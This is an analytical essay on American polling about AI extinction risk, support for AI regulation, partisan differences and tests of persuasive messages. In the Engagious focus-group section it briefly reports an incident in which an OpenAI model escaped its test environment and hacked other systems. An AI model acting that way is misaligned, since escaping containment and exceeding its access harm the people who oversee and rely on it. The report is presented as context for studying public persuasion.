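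In the table, fewer than 3% of those who disagreed mentioned science fiction, although a common guess is that talk of extinction strikes the public that way. Some may have thought it without writing it, and others called the idea far-fetched in different words, but a communicator who opens by apologising for sounding like science fiction is answering an objection that few people raised. "Not yet" was a much more common reason, and it is also the one most likely to be out of date, because respondents were judging the AI of 2023.

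Young adults' answers show why concern about a risk can't be used to measure how much priority people give it. In April 2023 they were the age group most concerned about AI ending humanity, yet in June those aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the CAIS statement. Among those who disagreed, 43% of younger respondents said other priorities mattered more, compared with 28% of older ones. Respondents mentioned climate change especially often.

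### Opinions formed on the spot

Most people had probably never thought about the chance of human extinction from AI before a pollster asked. Elsey and Moss warned that questions on such a new and complicated subject may draw out "pseudo-opinions" instead of meaningful attitudes. A pseudo-opinion is an answer made up to be helpful or to finish the survey. It isn't necessarily a lie, but it may change when the person is asked a second question.

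The Yahoo poll shows signs of this. While 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24% must have called both likely. The two answers could be reconciled with effort, but it is more plausible that many respondents rated each prediction without comparing it with the others. That 25% were concerned about an alien invasion in 2023 also suggests that respondents readily choose "somewhat concerned".

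However, YouGov's two polls of April 2023 got nearly the same result even though the questionnaire changed a lot. Answers made up on the spot can still lean consistently in one direction, because people draw on films, recent news or general feelings about technology. A stable total can also hide individuals who change their minds in both directions. To find out whether people hold settled views, a pollster would have to ask the same people twice, or first ask whether they had ever thought about the question.

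People may also hide what they think, for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. To check for this, Elsey and Moss asked respondents what share of the public they thought would call extinction from AI within 10 years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said so themselves. Elsey and Moss could not tell whether some people were concealing their belief or respondents were overestimating how many others held it.

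### Why the figures fit together but don't form a trend

One person could give nearly all of these answers without contradicting herself. For example, she might think there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity this century and a 10% chance that nuclear war will. She could tell YouGov that she is somewhat concerned, because 5% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. She could also say that extinction from AI is only slightly likely in the next 10 years, pick nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction, agree with the CAIS statement, and rarely think about any of it.

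Joining the figures into a trend line would be a mistake for the same reason. YouGov's 46% in April 2023 measured concern, the Yahoo poll's 53% in October 2025 measured perceived likelihood, and Quinnipiac's 73% in September 2026 measured concern about a weaker claim. On a chart, they would look like growing public panic. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare and that most surveys are snapshots.

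By contrast, concern in response to YouGov's repeated question fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024. According to YouGov (2025), it then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in a June sample of 1,112 adult citizens. By early April 2026 it was back to 45%. Even these figures are not fully comparable, because some samples covered all adults and others only citizens, and the surrounding questions changed.

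Since then concern has probably risen, but unevenly. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported concern among 61% of liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and 44% of conservatives, compared with 45% in 2023. On a separate question in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. A communicator who learned in 2023 that liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about extinction should check whether that is still true.

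### What a communicator may fairly write

All of these polls describe Americans, so none of them supports a sentence about "the public" elsewhere. For an American audience, each kind of figure supports a sentence like these:

| Kind of figure | Fair | Not fair |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | "In spring 2026, 45% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race." | "Nearly half of Americans expect AI to end the human race." |
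| Concern about a possible threat | "In September 2026, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI might threaten human survival." | "Three-quarters of Americans are terrified of AI." |
| Likelihood | "In October 2025, about half of Americans called it very or somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity someday." | "Most Americans think AI will destroy humanity." |
| Rank | "Asked in 2023 for the single most likely cause of human extinction, about 4% of Americans chose AI and 42% nuclear war." | "Only 4% of Americans think AI could cause extinction." |
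| Priority | "In June 2023, about six in ten Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority." | "Most Americans think AI is as dangerous as nuclear war." |
| Everyday worry | "In early 2025, more than half of Americans said they worried about AI only a little or not at all." | "Most Americans think AI is safe." |

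## Support for regulation, political priority and the effect of messages

Polls suggest that most people in the US already want rules for AI, though campaigners for AI safety often assume that they first have to persuade the public.

The AI Policy Institute launched in 2023 with a poll of 1,001 US voters, which YouGov carried out from 18 to 21 July. Its *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reported that 72% preferred to slow down AI development and 8% to speed it up. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that 56% supported having a federal agency regulate AI and 14% did not. The institute said in its release that it aimed to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to "pressure lawmakers to take action".

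Other pollsters have since found similar results. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was developing too fast and 2% that it was developing too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported 64% and 8% for the same two answers, from a September probability-sample poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 80% of adults supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky system. These polls support the general claim, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question.

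### How the question sets the size of the majority

*AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of every question in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll. The highest figures came from three statements presented without a counterargument. Between 82% and 86% agreed that powerful AI systems need a guaranteed off switch, that Congress should address the risk of losing control, and that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Acquiescence bias probably raised all three figures. The statement about Congress also began by asserting that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems", so respondents couldn't agree that Congress should act without also agreeing with that claim.

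Support for federal oversight was lower and more varied. The institute asked about it in eight ways:

| Question | Gives an argument against oversight? | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | No | 78% | 8% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | Yes | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | Yes | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | Yes | 68% | 20% |
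| A formal safety review before release | Yes | 65% | 19% |
| Required or voluntary review | No | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | Yes | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national security risks | Yes | 59% | 23% |

One objection to these results is that an advocate chose the questions. The AI Policy Institute replies that it publishes its wording and relies mainly on forced choices, with each option "paired against its strongest objection". Publishing the wording is a safeguard because it lets anyone check the claim about pairing, which is only partly true. Six of the eight questions give an argument against oversight, and support in those six ran from 59% to 71%. The 78% in the institute's headline finding comes from one of the other two, where the guardrails option mentioned bioweapons and AI evading human control, while the "no regulation" option mentioned no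 benefits.

Even the six balanced questions leave out some of the best arguments against regulation. The institute's own report says that sceptics point to faster drug discovery, wider access to legal and medical expertise, and gains for small businesses, but none of these appears in any question. Voters instead read about red tape, slower innovation and government control. Competition with China is another strong argument, but in a poll not run by the institute, 8 in 10 voters chose a careful approach over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact size of the institute's majorities, but gives little reason to doubt that they exist.

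Support for a policy depends as much on the alternative offered as on the arguments. A ban on local data centres was chosen by 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and by 38% when it was data centres with AI guardrails. These answers are consistent, because a voter who likes regulated data centres best and unregulated ones least would choose the ban in the first question and reject it in the second. Support for a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's fell even more, from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when it was guardrails. A communicator who quotes "57% want to ban local data centres" without the alternative leaves out half of the comparison. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about data centres without offering a rival policy and found 49% opposed to one in their area, 21% in favour and 30% neutral.

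Questions about pausing AI show a smaller effect. In spring 2023, YouGov asked three versions of a question about a pause on some AI development, which an open letter had called for. It found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% against. Rethink Priorities suspected that one version, which mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders who had signed the letter, pushed people towards agreeing. It ran its own version, which mentioned only that "some" leaders had signed and that others disagreed, and found 51% in favour and 25% against. The more neutral wording may explain the difference, but the two organisations also used different panels, and one of YouGov's versions got 60% support even though it included a statement of opposition.

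Nearly identical questions can give different results too. Rethink Priorities asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and estimated that 70% of adults would say yes and 21% no. Three months earlier, Monmouth University had asked almost the same question and found 55% in favour and 41% against. Wording can explain little of that gap, so the more likely explanations are differences in the samples, the timing and the surrounding questions.

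### Whether concern crosses party lines

In an AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press story on the poll, opens by saying that worries about AI cross party lines. Many communicators assume that AI is one of the few issues on which Democrats and Republicans agree, but the parties differed by 22 percentage points on this question.

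The AI Policy Institute called party differences "negligible" in June. For example, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed with the statement about the off switch. But in YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Either the questions measured different things or opinion changed over the summer.

At least part of this is due to the questions. When more than four in five people agree with a statement, there is little room for the parties to differ, whereas only people with strong views choose "very serious". The institute's own poll shows the same pattern. In it, 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, but 40% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "mostly concerned", the strongest answer.

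The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. If the poll's overall design effect of about 1.85 applies to both groups, the 12-point gap between them in strong concern has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is probably real. The 5-point gap on the off switch has a margin of about 7 points, so the true gap could be zero or as large as 12 points. The poll is too small to show that this gap is negligible.

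Other polls also show how much answers depend on the question. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries on AI regulation and acting independently. Six in 10 Democrats chose coordination and 6 in 10 Republicans chose independence, a gap of about 20 points. A month later, the AI Policy Institute asked whether people supported or opposed working with other countries on shared safety standards, and the gap was 6 points, with 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in favour. In the AP-NORC poll, the same respondents who differed by 22 points on the pace of AI gave similar answers about keeping it under human control.

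But opinion has also changed since the institute's 2023 poll, in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In YouGov's repeated polling since then, concern about AI ending humanity has risen by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. Democrats and Republicans may have moved further apart over the summer of 2026. In YouGov's May poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, compared with 76% and 54% in AP-NORC's September poll. Between the two polls, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown and President Trump opposed one, which could have influenced his supporters. But the polls used different samples, so the lower Republican figure is only weak evidence that opinion changed.

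A communicator should therefore separate the assumption that most Democrats and most Republicans want AI kept under human control, which fits the evidence, from the assumption that the two groups are equally worried about AI, which no longer does.

### Wide support, low priority

In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This doesn't show that people will vote based on the issue, because respondents can rate every item on a list as important. To measure salience, meaning how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues, pollsters have to make people choose between them.

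The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain reports that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, about 2% thought it likely and put AI in their top two. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with between 5% and 6% of other voters. Rounding makes these shares rough, but they suggest that thinking extinction likely does little to make AI a political priority.

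The magazine's headline overstated the result by saying these voters "don't care". In this poll, a voter who ranks AI third, behind prices and health care, would look the same as one who never thinks about it. Jain attributes the result to the danger staying theoretical while people see no effect on their lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened.

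The AI Policy Institute acknowledged in 2023 that AI was less salient than other issues. In its 2026 poll, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this prediction doesn't show what they themselves will care about.

### Why a poll can't choose the message

If most people already favour regulation but few give it priority, a communicator needs to know which message would change that. An ordinary poll can't answer this, because it measures what people think now. Since 86% already agree that powerful AI needs an off switch, a message about off switches has few people left to convince, and the 86% reveals nothing about whether hearing it would make anyone contact a politician. The quantity that matters is

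effect of a message = average result among people who saw it − average result among people who did not

and the comparison is fair only if chance decided who saw it. Otherwise, the two groups may have differed from the start.

People who warn about AI disagree mainly about whether to lead with extinction or with nearer harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues for nearer harms. It cites research finding that reminders of death make people defensive, and that people engage more easily with risks they can relate to their own lives. It also notes that online searches for "AI extinction" have stayed very low, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

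A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages against one another, so some themes will rank above others whether all 18 messages persuade people or none do. Everyone in the study saw messages, so without a comparison group it can't show that any message changed people's views or led them to act. Each theme was also represented by only three messages. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled the mental health average well below zero, and without it the average was about zero. The jobs theme ranked first, but while people in the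 researchers' focus groups cared about jobs, they rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action.

### The case for saying "extinction"

People on the other side of the dispute start from what they believe is true. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For someone who accepts the title's claim, job losses are a separate problem with different remedies. Retraining workers would not stop a company from building a superintelligence, and a public that had heard only about jobs would have no reason to demand that it stop. The AI Policy Institute made a similar choice in 2023, when it said it would focus on extinction and other catastrophes, although much of the public discussion was about jobs.

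Supporters of this approach also cite history. *Effective AI Outreach* argues that the campaigns for nuclear disarmament turned an abstract fear into a crisis the public cared about, and that governments then acted. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was never that abstract, because people had seen what happened to Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War.

Soares has also tried to measure the effect of making the case directly. On 11 March 2026 he gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard, followed by a conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and then audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment,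 if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. But respondents chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

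The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and 93% agreed with the CAIS statement before it began. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the comparison. There was no control group, and people who have just heard an argument may feel pressure to agree with it, even anonymously. Nobody was surveyed after the event, so we don't know whether any changes of view lasted even a week. The survey is some evidence that a direct argument doesn't automatically repel interested people, but it is weak evidence about how people who would never attend such a talk would react.

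### Tests with other messages

A third option is to use both kinds of message in sequence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script cited the heads of AI companies to support its warning of catastrophe, which worked fairly well with liberals but failed with conservatives. The second script instead cited a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and respondents then found the future dangers much more plausible. Engagious recommends starting with present problems, moving to the incident, and only then raising catastrophe and regulation.

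This is a useful hypothesis about how to make extinction risk believable. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds and did not randomly assign people to the versions, so the incident may not account for all of the improvement. In the first round, Engagious also found support for six specific policies even among people who didn't worry about catastrophe, which suggests that a campaign for those policies may not need to convince people of extinction risk first.

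Randomised tests provide stronger evidence, but the available ones concern work and the economy. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read a randomly assigned optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. The balanced one raised it by 4.0 and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

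Changing opinions did not produce more activism. Reading a statement that wasn't pessimistic lowered people's willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points, and the researchers conclude that, overall, the statements reduced political mobilisation. Almost 43% of people said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% of the sample actually signed one. This gap is a strong reason for caution about any message test that relies on what people say they would do, including the one by Trippenbach and colleagues.

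Another experiment casts doubt on the assumption that people are more alarmed by AI when they expect it sooner. In March 2024, researchers told randomly chosen groups that AI capable of replacing many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. According to UC Merced, people told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant date. The experiment was about job losses, and warnings about extinction might have a different effect.

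Neither experiment compared a warning about extinction with one about nearer harms, so they can't settle the dispute. A suitable test would randomly assign people to read about nearer harms, extinction, both in the order Engagious suggests, or an unrelated subject. It would then measure their priorities and actions, preferably again some weeks later. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

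n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where *p* is the share who would give the answer anyway, *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting it. For a 5-point difference around a share of 50%, *n* is about 1,570, or some 6,300 people across four groups. Battiston and colleagues recruited almost twice that many.
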